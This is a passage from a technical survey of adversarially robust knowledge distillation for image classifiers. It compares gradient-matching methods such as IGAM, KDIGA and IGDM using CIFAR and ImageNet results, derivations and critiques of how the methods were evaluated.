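|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.7 | 7.95 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 60.4 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Transferred weights, CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 17.2 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
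| IGAM, CIFAR-10 | 62.39 | 34.31 | 29.59 | 24.05 | 21.74 |
| IGAM, MNIST | 73.16 | 41.41 | 33.09 | 23.35 | 17.67 |

The MNIST teacher's student did better against weak attacks, but the CIFAR-10 teacher's student was more robust against 20-step attacks. Chan and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being harder than MNIST and more similar to CIFAR-100, so its teacher probably learned more relevant features.

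The experiments on Tiny-ImageNet used teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the images shrunk by resizing or cropping. The students were more robust than ordinary networks and networks with transferred weights, and the choice between resizing and cropping made no visible difference. However, the only attack was five-step PGD, and some of the CIFAR students lost much of their apparent robustness when the attack ran for more than five steps.

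### What each gradient term contributes

Chan and colleagues varied the weights of the two gradient terms for the CIFAR-100 student with the CIFAR-10 teacher. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Weight on the adversarial term | Weight on the squared difference | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 78.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 77.4 | 4.34 |
| 1 | 10 | 74.3 | 7.37 |
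| 2 | 10 | 62.4 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 62.9 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 61.8 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 58.9 | 16.0 |

The discriminator accounts for most of the robustness in this experiment. Alone, it reaches 16.0% robust accuracy, compared with 3.9% for the squared difference alone. Adding the squared difference to the discriminator improves both clean and robust accuracy. However, raising the discriminator's weight from 0 to 2 reduces clean accuracy by 16 points.

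These results don't show that a discriminator is better than direct matching. A weight of 10 on the squared difference left clean accuracy almost the same as with ordinary training, so the weight may have been too low. With the MNIST teacher, Chan and colleagues used a weight of 200 on the squared difference and only 0.1 on the adversarial term. Shao and colleagues did not include IGAM in their CIFAR-10 comparison, so their results don't show which method is better either.

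### Cost and remaining doubts

An IGAM epoch took 347 seconds, including a share of the time for fitting the teacher's output layer, compared with 815 seconds for an epoch of adversarial training. Over 200 epochs, that is about 19 hours instead of 45. The 19 hours exclude the teacher's own adversarial training, which is needed only if no suitable robust model is available to download.

The discriminator is small, with four or five convolutional layers, but it makes training harder to set up. Training two networks against each other is often unstable. If the discriminator learns too quickly, it identifies the student's gradients almost perfectly, and the adversarial term then provides almost no signal for improving them. Chan and colleagues updated the discriminator only once for every five or ten student updates. They chose the settings by grid search, and the best weights ranged from 0.1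 to 5 for the adversarial term and from 10 to 200 for the squared difference. Applying IGAM to a new pair of tasks will probably require repeating this search.

Chan and colleagues say that IGAM did not beat the best robustness of its time. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists IGAM at 43.00% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 56.43% for TRADES. MixACM's own method trains the student to match the strongest activation in each channel of the teacher's intermediate layers, without adversarial examples or input gradients for the student. It reached 53.93% under AutoAttack, with 90.76% clean accuracy. The comparison with IGAM isn't quite fair, because MixACM's teacher was trained on CIFAR-10, while IGAM's was trained on Tiny-ImageNet. By April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, listed several CIFAR-10 models with about 71%, some trained on 50 million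 extra synthetic images.

Chan and colleagues tested IGAM only against FGSM and PGD. There appears to be no published retest with AutoAttack, and Awais and colleagues leave its AutoAttack result blank in their comparison. In earlier work with Jie Fu, the same three researchers had developed a related method without a teacher, using a discriminator to make a network's input gradients resemble the input images. They reported 15.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.26%. IGAM may hold up better because it is trained to match gradients from a robust teacher, but until someone tests it with AutoAttack, its PGD scores are only upper limits on its robustness.

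## Matching gradients through differences of outputs

KDIGA and IGAM both compute the student's input gradient and then differentiate it again. The indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, avoids the second differentiation by comparing how much each model's output changes between two points on opposite sides of the image. IGDM adds a loss term to methods that already train on perturbed images, such as ARD. Its results include AutoAttack accuracy throughout.

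### From output differences to gradients

Let δ be the perturbation that the attack finds for an image x during training. The full expansion of the logits around x has a first-order term, which contains the Jacobian, followed by a second-order term q(δ), a third-order term c(δ) and so on:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + J(x)\,\delta + q(\delta) + c(\delta) + \dots$$

Replacing δ with −δ changes the sign of the odd-order terms only:

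$$f(x-\delta) = f(x) - J(x)\,\delta + q(\delta) - c(\delta) + \dots$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(x), q(δ) and every other even-order term:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) = 2J(x)\,\delta + 2c(\delta) + \dots$$

If the remaining terms are small, two models with the same output difference also have the same Jδ, the first-order change along the attack direction.

For example, the logit 2x + 3x² + 5x³ has a slope of 2 at x = 0. With δ = 0.1, the logit is 0.235 at x + δ and −0.175 at x − δ. Dividing the difference by 2δ = 0.2 gives an estimated slope of 2.05. Comparing only x and x + δ would give 2.35, because the second-order term would not cancel.

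ReLU networks have kinks instead of smooth curves, so this expansion doesn't describe them beyond the nearest kink. An exact formula covers both cases:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) = \int_{-1}^{1} J(x+s\,\delta)\,\delta\;ds$$

The output difference is therefore twice the average slope along the line from x − δ to x + δ. KDIGA matches the slope at x itself, which can change completely at the next kink. The average that IGDM matches covers the whole width of the attack radius, so it is more relevant to an attacker.

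Cancelling the even-order terms also has a drawback, because changes in output that are the same at x + δ and x − δ don't affect the difference. Suppose the teacher's margin is 1 everywhere, while the student's is 1 at x but −1 at both x + δ and x − δ. The output difference is zero for both models, but the student misclassifies both perturbed points. IGDM therefore needs a companion loss that trains the student on x + δ directly, and the methods it extends all have one.

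### One direction at a time

A single δ gives K constraints, one for each class, on the K × d entries of the Jacobian. For a CIFAR-100 image, that is 100 constraints on 307,200 entries. Training for 200 epochs gives at most 200 directions per image in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the student changes between epochs, so IGDM can't determine the whole Jacobian at any one image.

The loss does cover the directions that matter most for robustness. Lee and colleagues' derivation works for any pair of small perturbations, but they chose the attack's δ because the attack follows the gradient, which makes Jδ large. Along a random direction, both models' outputs would hardly change, and the loss would contain little information. The attack also finds a new δ each time an image is used, so a student that has learned to match the teacher along one direction is then tested along another.

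Sobolev training with random projections instead mixes the outputs at random and computes all 3,072 input derivatives of that mixture, but it has to backpropagate twice.

### The loss, and the methods it extends

IGDM adds one term to the loss of an existing method:

$$L = L_{base} + \alpha\,\frac{n}{N}\,D\Big(f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta) - f_T(x-\delta)\Big)$$

Here n is the current epoch and N is the total number of epochs, so the weight grows steadily from near zero to α. D measures the discrepancy between the two differences. Lee and colleagues used the KL divergence and found that L1 and L2 distances gave almost the same results. The KL divergence requires probabilities, but a difference of outputs can be negative, so an implementation has to convert the differences to probabilities first. Their equations omit this step, and squared error is simpler for anyone reimplementing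 the method.

The term contains only ordinary outputs. The student processes x − δ as well as x + δ, and one round of backpropagation updates its weights.

The base method can be ARD or one of its successors. RSLAD, which stands for robust soft label adversarial distillation, dates from 2021, and AdaAD, adaptive adversarial distillation, from 2023. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, set out their objectives side by side:

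| Method | The attack increases the gap between | Training reduces the gap between |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | The true label and the student's output on the perturbed image | The teacher's output on the clean image and the student's on the perturbed one |
| RSLAD | The teacher's output on the clean image and the student's on the perturbed one | The same two outputs |
| AdaAD | The teacher's and the student's outputs on the same perturbed image | The same two outputs |

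RSLAD replaces the label in ARD's attack with the teacher's probabilities. AdaAD departs further from ARD by searching for the perturbation on which the teacher and student disagree most and training the student to agree with the teacher there. An AdaAD student therefore learns to react to perturbations as its teacher does, while ARD and RSLAD train the student not to react at all. IGDM trains the student to reproduce the teacher's reaction, so it conflicts slightly with ARD and RSLAD but not with AdaAD.

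The best value of α depends heavily on the base method. For a ResNet18 student on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues used 100 with ARD, 10 with RSLAD and 70 with AdaAD when the teacher was BDM-AT, a WideResNet trained partly on generated images. On CIFAR-10 with a different teacher, they used 5, 0.9 and 5. They found all six values by grid search. A rough value may be enough, at least with ARD. On CIFAR-100, every α from 20 to 300 gave between 27.85% and 28.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although clean accuracy was about two points lower at 300 than at 100.

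### How linear the models need to be

Lee and colleagues justify the first-order approximation with the earlier measurements, in which its error was between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output in three robust teachers. The error stayed small throughout adversarial training and ARD, but not during ordinary training, so IGDM is poorly suited to students trained only on clean images.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they look. They used random noise, whereas IGDM uses adversarial perturbations, along which networks tend to be less linear. They also divided the error by the size of the whole output:

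$$\frac{\|f(x+\xi) - f(x) - J(x)\,\xi\|}{\|f(x+\xi)\|}$$

IGDM depends on the change in the output, since f(x) cancels. Suppose the logit vector has norm 10, the noise ξ moves it by 0.2, and the linear approximation misses 0.12 of that movement. The error is then 1.2% of the output but 60% of the change, so the approximation would give little information about the slope.

The measurements overstate the approximation error in one respect, because they include the even-order errors that IGDM's two-sided difference removes. A more suitable test would compare f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) with 2Jδ, using the attack's own δ, and divide the error by the size of the output difference. Lee and colleagues don't report this test, but they do report that the two models' gradients became more similar when they added IGDM, so the approximation was good enough to have some effect on the gradients at x.

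### Robust accuracy under AutoAttack

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in percent for ResNet18 students at a radius of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 teacher is BDM-AT, with 38.83% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 teacher is LTD, a WideResNet trained on softened labels, with 56.94% robust accuracy.

| Base method | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with IGDM | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
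| Adversarial training | 18.86 | 29.16 | 41.12 | 49.63 |
| TRADES | 22.02 | 25.50 | 47.09 | 48.83 |
| ARD | 24.77 | 28.79 | 49.49 | 50.20 |
| RSLAD | 26.76 | 29.78 | 52.13 | 53.10 |
| AdaAD | 28.06 | 30.32 | 52.79 | 54.02 |

IGDM improved all three distillation methods, by 2.3 to 4.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.7 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 61.51% to 61.62% with ARD on CIFAR-100 and from 64.43% to 64.44% with AdaAD. Gradient masking is a much less likely explanation for these gains than for KDIGA's or IGAM's scores under PGD, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

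The jump from 18.86% to 29.16% for adversarial training is the largest in the table, but it isn't a fair measure of gradient matching. Adversarial training has no teacher, so adding IGDM also adds everything the student can learn from one. ARD adds a teacher without a gradient term and reaches 24.77%, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Still, adversarial training with IGDM does slightly better than ARD with IGDM, even though its student learns its answers from the labels and only has to match how the teacher's output changes between two images, not the output on any single image. That change evidently contains much of the teacher's knowledge about which classes are easy to confuse.

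Part of the difference between the two datasets comes from the teachers. With an LTD teacher on CIFAR-100, IGDM raised ARD from 25.74% to 27.84% and AdaAD from 27.81% to 28.87%. The gain over AdaAD was about the same as on CIFAR-10.

Results were similar for other students and datasets, and AutoAttack accuracy rose in every combination that Lee and colleagues list. On CIFAR-100 with BDM-AT, a MobileNetV2 trained with RSLAD improved from 26.18% to 29.32%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ARD improved from 48.24% to 52.95%. On Tiny-ImageNet, AdaAD improved only from 20.60% to 21.17%. Lee and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so a gain of half a point in any single comparison could be chance.

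### Time and memory

AdaAD is slow because its attack has to backpropagate through the large teacher at each of its ten steps. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that attacks the student alone, as ARD does. These are the figures for a ResNet18 student on CIFAR-100 with the BDM-AT teacher:

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Minutes per epoch | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 28.06 | 10.62 | 4,711 |
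| AdaAD with IGDM | 30.32 | 11.21 | 4,711 |
| AdaAD, attack on student only | 25.62 | 2.26 | 2,063 |
| AdaAD with IGDM, attack on student only | 29.34 | 3.36 | 2,611 |

IGDM adds about 6% to the training time of full AdaAD and no memory. It adds nearly half to the training time of the faster version, which leaves the teacher out of the attack, and about a quarter to its memory, because the extra passes are a larger share of the work. Even so, the faster version with IGDM is more robust than full AdaAD without it and takes about a third of the time, or 11 hours instead of 35 over 200 epochs. Leaving the teacher out of the attack lowers AdaAD's robustness by 2.4 points without IGDM but only 1.0 with it, so for most purposes the configuration in the last row of the table is the sensible place to start.

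Lee and Chung later kept the teacher in the attack with less computation. They compute the input gradient of one of the teacher's logits once, at the clean image, and use it to predict how that logit changes as the attack proceeds. Their attack was nearly four times as fast as AdaAD's, with comparable robustness.

### Flat targets and direct matching

IGDM might work just by making the student smoother. A robust teacher's output changes little between x − δ and x + δ, so training the student to match that change could amount to pushing the student's own change towards zero. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the teacher's change with zero. They also tried adding the penalty from TRADES, which reduces the gap between the student's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. In a separate experiment, they replaced IGDM with direct gradient matching, which computes both models' gradients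 and penalises the discrepancy between them.

All of these students are ResNet18 networks that learned from BDM-AT on CIFAR-100, with ARD as the base. The table shows the weight that gave each term its best AutoAttack accuracy.

| Term added to ARD | Weights tried | Best weight | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.77 | 61.51 |
| Difference from zero | 1 to 30 | 10 | 25.98 | 52.21 |
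| TRADES penalty | 1 to 30 | 20 | 26.30 | 50.87 |
| Direct gradient matching | 1 to 10,000 | 10 | 25.33 | 61.05 |
| IGDM | 20 to 300 | 100 | 28.79 | 61.62 |

Smoothing improves robustness slightly but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points. IGDM improves robustness more than twice as much without that loss, so the teacher's actual differences must contribute to the gain.

Direct matching had almost no effect at small weights and did harm at larger ones. With a weight of 10,000, the student had 19.18% robust accuracy and 43.22% clean accuracy. Direct matching brought the student's gradients somewhat closer to the teacher's in distance but hardly changed their direction. Since it largely failed to match the gradients, these results don't show that matched gradients are useless. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. They consider an input gradient a low-level quantity,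 much like the image itself, and liken matching it to comparing two pictures pixel by pixel. Small weights don't align the gradients, and large ones stop the rest of the loss from converging. Srinivas and Fleuret also had trouble getting a gradient loss to fall in deeper networks.

The formula for this control contains the derivative of every output, which for CIFAR-100 means 100 backward passes per model. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they computed all of these derivatives or combined the outputs first. Combining them would constrain much less of the Jacobian.

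### Why direct matching helped KDIGA

These results seem to contradict those of Shao and colleagues, who improved ARD by 5.1 and 6.8 points when they also matched loss gradients directly. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that both results can be right.

The choice of attack isn't the reason. Shao and colleagues measured robustness with PGD, but direct matching did little for the robustness of Lee and colleagues' ARD student under PGD as well, raising it from 30.23% to 30.80% at best.

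The type of gradient could matter, because KDIGA's single loss gradient may be an easier target than the derivatives of 100 outputs. The number of classes could matter too. Any of nine other classes can overtake the correct one on CIFAR-10, and any of 99 can on CIFAR-100, but a loss gradient covers one combination of these possibilities. The teachers also differed. Shao and colleagues used an older WideResNet trained with TRADES.

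The most convincing explanation is that the ARD baselines differed in strength. Shao and colleagues gave the labels half the weight in the loss, and their ARD student, a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, had 20.73% robust accuracy under PGD and 91.65% clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues' ARD student, with the same architecture and dataset, had 52.16% and 84.18%. Almost any limit on input gradients can help a student that has given up so much robustness for clean accuracy, but a crude gradient penalty can add much less when the student already trains entirely on the teacher's outputs under attack.

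Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The obvious experiment is to add KDIGA's loss-gradient term to ARD without labels, on CIFAR-10, and evaluate the student with AutoAttack. Lee and Chung leave KDIGA out of their comparisons and mention it only as one of several methods that give up robustness to avoid the computationally heavy attack during training. Until someone runs this experiment, direct matching is worth trying when clean accuracy has to stay high, and IGDM is the better choice when the student must be as robust as possible.

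### Matched gradients or more matched outputs?

IGDM's success doesn't prove that aligned gradients make the student robust. The module also lets the student learn from the teacher at another point, x − δ, and the extra point might help by itself.

The algebra shows how close the two explanations are. Write e₊ and e₋ for the student's error at x + δ and x − δ, meaning the difference between its output and the teacher's. With squared error, the IGDM term is

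$$\|e_+ - e_-\|^2$$

AdaAD already trains the student to make e₊ zero. If it succeeded completely, the IGDM term would be ‖e₋‖², which is plain output matching at x − δ. In practice e₊ is never quite zero, and the IGDM term then does not penalise an error that is the same at x + δ and x − δ, although output matching would.

Lee and colleagues argue that matching the teacher's outputs at two points isn't enough to capture its gradients. They tested this with AdaAD, which can match outputs on both the clean and the perturbed image, although its published version puts all the weight on the perturbed one. Moving a quarter of the weight to the clean image lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 27.82% to 27.42%. Moving half gave 27.24% and moving three quarters gave 25.51%, while IGDM reached 30.32%.

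That conclusion goes too far. The total weight was fixed, so adding the clean point reduced the weight on the perturbed one, which is more useful for robustness. The added point was also x, whereas IGDM uses x − δ. Lee and colleagues don't report a fair test, which would keep AdaAD's loss unchanged and add output matching at x − δ with its own weight.

Evidence from a different method favours the simpler explanation. In 2024, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, matched outputs along the whole path of the attack. PGD visits a series of intermediate images on its way from x to x + δ, and most methods discard them. Dong and colleagues add a term for each one:

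$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x^{(i)})\,\|\,p_S(x^{(i)})\big)$$

The weight w_i is larger for images near the end of the path and for images where the student's probability for the correct class is far from the teacher's probability on the clean image. This loss contains no gradients.

Dong and colleagues' baseline already matched outputs on both the clean image and the final perturbed one. For a ResNet18 with a WideResNet teacher, also matching outputs on the intermediate images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.66% to 51.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.32% to 26.95% on CIFAR-100. IGDM's gains over AdaAD were 1.2 and 2.3 points. The teachers and baselines were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but matching more outputs produces an improvement of similar size. Clean accuracy fell slightly, by 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on CIFAR-100. The complete method,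 which also uses attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, reached 52.24% and 27.26% AutoAttack accuracy.

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) also uses more than one perturbed version of each image. It searches jointly for one example that is adversarial to the student and another that is favourable to the teacher, and aligns the student on both. Its ablations support using the two alignment terms together.

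None of this refutes the gradient explanation, because matching outputs at several points on a line also matches the average slopes between them. If both models were exactly linear within the radius, agreeing at x and x + δ would be the same as agreeing on the output at x and on Jδ. The evidence doesn't show whether the difference in IGDM's loss has any advantage over an equally weighted output term at the same point. Either version may be good enough for training a student, but showing that gradient alignment caused the robustness would require comparing the two.

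IGDM brings the student's outputs closer to its teacher's at points not used in training. On CIFAR-100 with random noise of up to 8/255, adding IGDM to ARD reduced the average distance between the two models' outputs from 0.239 to 0.131, and adding it to AdaAD reduced the distance from 0.179 to 0.129. The agreement along attack directions therefore extended to other directions.

### Results since 2025

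Later experiments found smaller gains on CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung distilled 15 robust teachers from RobustBench into ResNet18 students, using AdaAD with and without IGDM. Adding IGDM raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0 to 1.25 points, with a median gain of 0.21. Hongsin Lee is the first author of both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

One of the 15 teachers is the LTD model from the original CIFAR-10 experiments. IGDM raised AdaAD from 52.79% to 54.02% with this teacher in those experiments, but only from 53.24% to 53.45% in the new ones. The settings can explain some of the smaller gain. Lee and Chung used a weight of 1 for IGDM on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 in the original experiment with this teacher, and they don't appear to have tuned it for each teacher.

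IGDM did better on CIFAR-100 and with a smaller student. In averages over three training runs, it raised a ResNet18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 23.15% to 24.81%, but clean accuracy fell from 58.57% to 56.36%, a drop that the original experiments hadn't shown. A MobileNetV2's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.95% to 44.83% with one teacher but only from 43.01% to 43.57% with another.

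Lee and Chung also built their own method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), on top of AdaAD and IGDM. Its gradient term compares x + δ with the clean image instead of with x − δ. This saves a pass through the teacher, because the attack already requires the teacher's output on the clean image, but it brings back the even-order error. SAAD also gives more weight to images on which the teacher is less certain under attack. With the most robust of the 15 teachers, this weighting mattered far more than the gradient term. Adding IGDM to AdaAD raised the ResNet18 student's AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 44.94%, while SAAD raised it to 50.34%.

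## Choosing the teacher and the student

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. In experiments with KDIGA, some students resisted attacks better than their teachers, which raises the question of what the teacher's gradients contribute.

### KDIGA on ImageNet

Shao and colleagues tested KDIGA on ImageNet in 2021 with several teachers and students. Their most robust teacher was a ResNet50, adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255, or about 0.016. They attacked 1,000 test images with 40-step PGD, always at radii smaller than that training radius. The table gives accuracy in percent. ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention instead of convolutions.

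| Model | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ResNet50 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
| ResNet18, no teacher | 68.7 | 24.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet18, ordinary distillation | 66.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet18, KDIGA | 54.2 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 26.5 | 9.2 |
| ResNet34, KDIGA | 59.2 | 53.9 | 42.7 | 31.2 | 12.1 |
| ResNet50, KDIGA | 58.8 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 31.9 | 12.4 |
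| ResNet101, KDIGA | 60.3 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 33.1 | 12.7 |
| ViT-S/16, no teacher | 77.6 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| ViT-S/16, KDIGA | 77.7 | 65.3 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 11.1 |

Ordinary distillation transferred no robustness here, while KDIGA raised the ResNet18's accuracy at a radius of 0.003 from 1.5% to 37.5%. The benefit shrank as the radius grew, which the linearity bound allows. The KDIGA student kept about 69% of its correct answers at 0.003 and the teacher kept 94%, but at 0.01 these figures fell to 17% and 78%.

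A larger student helped a little. Going from ResNet18 to ResNet34 added about three points at 0.01, but moving to ResNet50 and then ResNet101 changed the result by only 0.3 points each time, or three images out of 1,000. Shao and colleagues suggest training a robust teacher of moderate size and transferring its robustness to a larger student. Their results do not yet support this plan, since the student reached 12.7% and the teacher 49.0%.

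The ResNet50 student is the most informative of the four because it has the same architecture as its teacher. With the right weights, it would reproduce the teacher exactly, yet it reached only 12.4% at 0.01, so its size can't explain the gap. More likely causes are the label term (half the weight in the distillation loss), the short training (50 epochs), and the lack of any constraint away from the training images.

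Fine-tuning preserved the vision transformer's high clean accuracy. At a perturbation size of 0.001, this student was more accurate than its teacher because it classified many more clean images correctly, but at 0.01 it was less accurate than the ResNet34. This approach might suit someone who already has an accurate model and expects only very small perturbations, although AutoAttack breaks the student much more often than PGD does at 0.003 and above.

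Shao and colleagues give no adversarial distillation result to compare with these, reporting that ARD trained very slowly on ImageNet and did not converge in their setting. They also list no adversarially trained ResNet18, so the table doesn't show what a network of that size could achieve.

### Students more robust than their teachers

Shao and colleagues also distilled four vision transformers that had no adversarial training into separate ResNet18 students. The table compares these students with the student distilled from the robust ResNet50. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are larger versions of ViT-S/16, and DeiT-S/16 has a similar design to ViT-S/16.

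| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher at 0.003 | Student, clean | Student at 0.003 | Student at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, robust | 63.1 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 9.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 24.6 | 60.0 | 32.7 | 3.3 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 77.7 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.5 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.3 | 14.6 | 64.7 | 26.6 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.0 | 23.4 | 65.9 | 28.6 | 1.4 |

All four students distilled from transformers had higher robust accuracy than their teachers at 0.003. ViT-S/16 had 24.6% and its student 32.7%. This gain came with a loss of clean accuracy. The student had 60.0%, while the same network had 69.0% after ordinary distillation from the same teacher.

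Shao and colleagues present these students as evidence that KDIGA can help even when the teacher isn't very robust, but the table suggests a less favorable explanation. The lower a student's clean accuracy, the higher its robust accuracy at 0.003, with only the last two students out of order. A penalty that simply flattened the students' loss to different degrees would produce the same trade-off. Even the robust ResNet50's student fits this pattern, though it stands out at 0.01.

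A student that is more robust than its teacher may still have learned something useful from the teacher's gradients. It could match the teacher's gradient at an image but have a loss that curves less nearby, which would make it more robust than the teacher.

### Gradient-norm penalties as a control

The question is whether the student benefits from the particular gradients it copies or only from having small ones. Expanding the squared distance between the two loss gradients separates these effects:

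$$\|g_S - g_T\|_2^2 = \|g_S\|_2^2 - 2\,g_S\cdot g_T + \|g_T\|_2^2$$

The first term is Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty from *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, which needs no teacher. The last term doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it, and the student learns from the teacher's gradient only through the middle term.

The directions of the gradients matter little while the student's gradient is much longer than the teacher's, and become important only once the two lengths are similar. If the student's gradient has length 4 and the teacher's has length 0.3, the distance between them is between 3.7 and 4.3 whatever their directions, so nearly all of the possible improvement comes from shortening the student's gradient.

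The same reasoning applies to reported gradient gaps. A student with a perfectly flat loss would have a gap equal to the length of the teacher's gradient. If the teacher's gradients in the CIFAR-10 experiments had an average length of about 0.587, a flat student would have matched them as well as the KDIGA student did. Shao and colleagues don't report that length or compare KDIGA with a gradient-norm penalty.

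The control needs four students with the same architecture, starting weights and training schedule. All four would learn from the labels and the teacher's outputs, and they would differ only in the gradient term:

| Student | Gradient term | What the student can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 2 | ‖g_S‖ | To have small gradients |
| 3 | The difference between ‖g_S‖ and ‖g_T‖ | How steep the teacher's loss is at each image |
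| 4 | ‖g_S − g_T‖ | The steepness and the direction |

Each term should have its own tuned weight, because a fixed weight could favour one term by accident. The fairest comparison is a plot of robust accuracy under AutoAttack against clean accuracy for a range of weights, with several training runs for each weight. If the curves for students 2 and 4 coincide, the teacher's gradients added nothing. If student 4 does better than student 3, the direction of the gradient carries useful information. Running the experiment with both a robust teacher and an ordinary vision transformer would show whether that information depends on the teacher's robustness.

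The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. When Zagoruyko and Komodakis ran a comparison of this kind for clean accuracy, the penalty without a teacher gave much of the improvement. For IGDM, Lee and colleagues found that training the student towards a zero output difference reduced its gradient distance from the teacher from 0.142 to 0.118 but raised the gradients' cosine similarity only from 0.439 to 0.464. Copying the teacher's output differences raised the similarity to 0.571 and produced a more robust student. The direction of the teacher's gradients therefore seems to matter in adversarial distillation, but whether it matters for KDIGA on clean images is an open question.

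### Why robust teachers can fail

In adversarial distillation, very robust teachers can produce poor students. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to images that the teacher can classify robustly but the student cannot.

Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. For each architecture, they counted the training images that all 60 models misclassified at the epoch where each model was most robust, and called these images "robustly unlearnable" for that architecture. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet18 and 1,559 for the large WideResNet-34-10. Since larger networks can learn many of these images, bad labels or damaged pictures can't fully explain the errors.

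The mathematical model has two classes and inputs made of several patches. One patch contains a robust feature that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. In most inputs this feature is u, which the student can learn. In a few it is v, which the student can't detect because its weights are fixed at zero in that direction. Both teachers are robust. The "good" teacher can't detect v either, so it gives each class a probability of one half on those inputs. The "bad" teacher is more capable because it recognises v, and it classifies those inputs confidently.

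The derivative of the distillation loss explains what happens next. Let s be the student's output on the perturbed input and t the teacher's output on the clean one, both signed so that positive values favour the correct class. With the logistic function σ, which turns an output into a probability,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sigma(s) - \sigma(t)$$

On an input with feature v, the student starts with an output near zero and a probability of about one half. With the good teacher, the derivative is close to zero, so training barely changes the student. With the bad teacher, σ(t) is almost 1, so the derivative stays near −1/2 and training keeps pushing the student towards higher confidence. The student cannot use v, so it memorises the random noise in that training input instead.

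Lee and Chung prove that the student learns u with either teacher. But with the bad teacher, the student also memorises noise that an attacker can use to overpower u, and its error under attack on new inputs is at least about one half. With the good teacher, this error approaches zero, even when training lasts long enough for a student of the bad teacher to memorise the noise. Adversarial training on plain labels fails in the same way as distillation from the bad teacher, because labels also assign full confidence to one class.

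The proof concerns a two-layer network that cannot detect one feature at all, a much stricter limit than any real student has, but experiments on real images make the explanation more believable. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As that share rose, a ResNet18 distilled from a confident teacher lost robust test accuracy while its robust training accuracy stayed high, a pattern called robust overfitting. A student distilled from a less confident teacher remained stable even at 20%.

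They also compared five distillation methods with two public WideResNet teachers. One was trained on generated images, and its predictions on the unlearnable images had an average entropy of 0.059. The other was trained on softened labels and had an average entropy of 1.882. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and its maximum for ten classes is about 2.30. The table gives the students' final AutoAttack accuracy and the drop in robust accuracy from the best epoch to the last.

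| Method | AutoAttack, confident teacher | AutoAttack, uncertain teacher | Drop, confident teacher | Drop, uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 49.62 | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 48.66 | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 49.86 | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 52.08 | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 52.73 | 5.06 | 0.71 |

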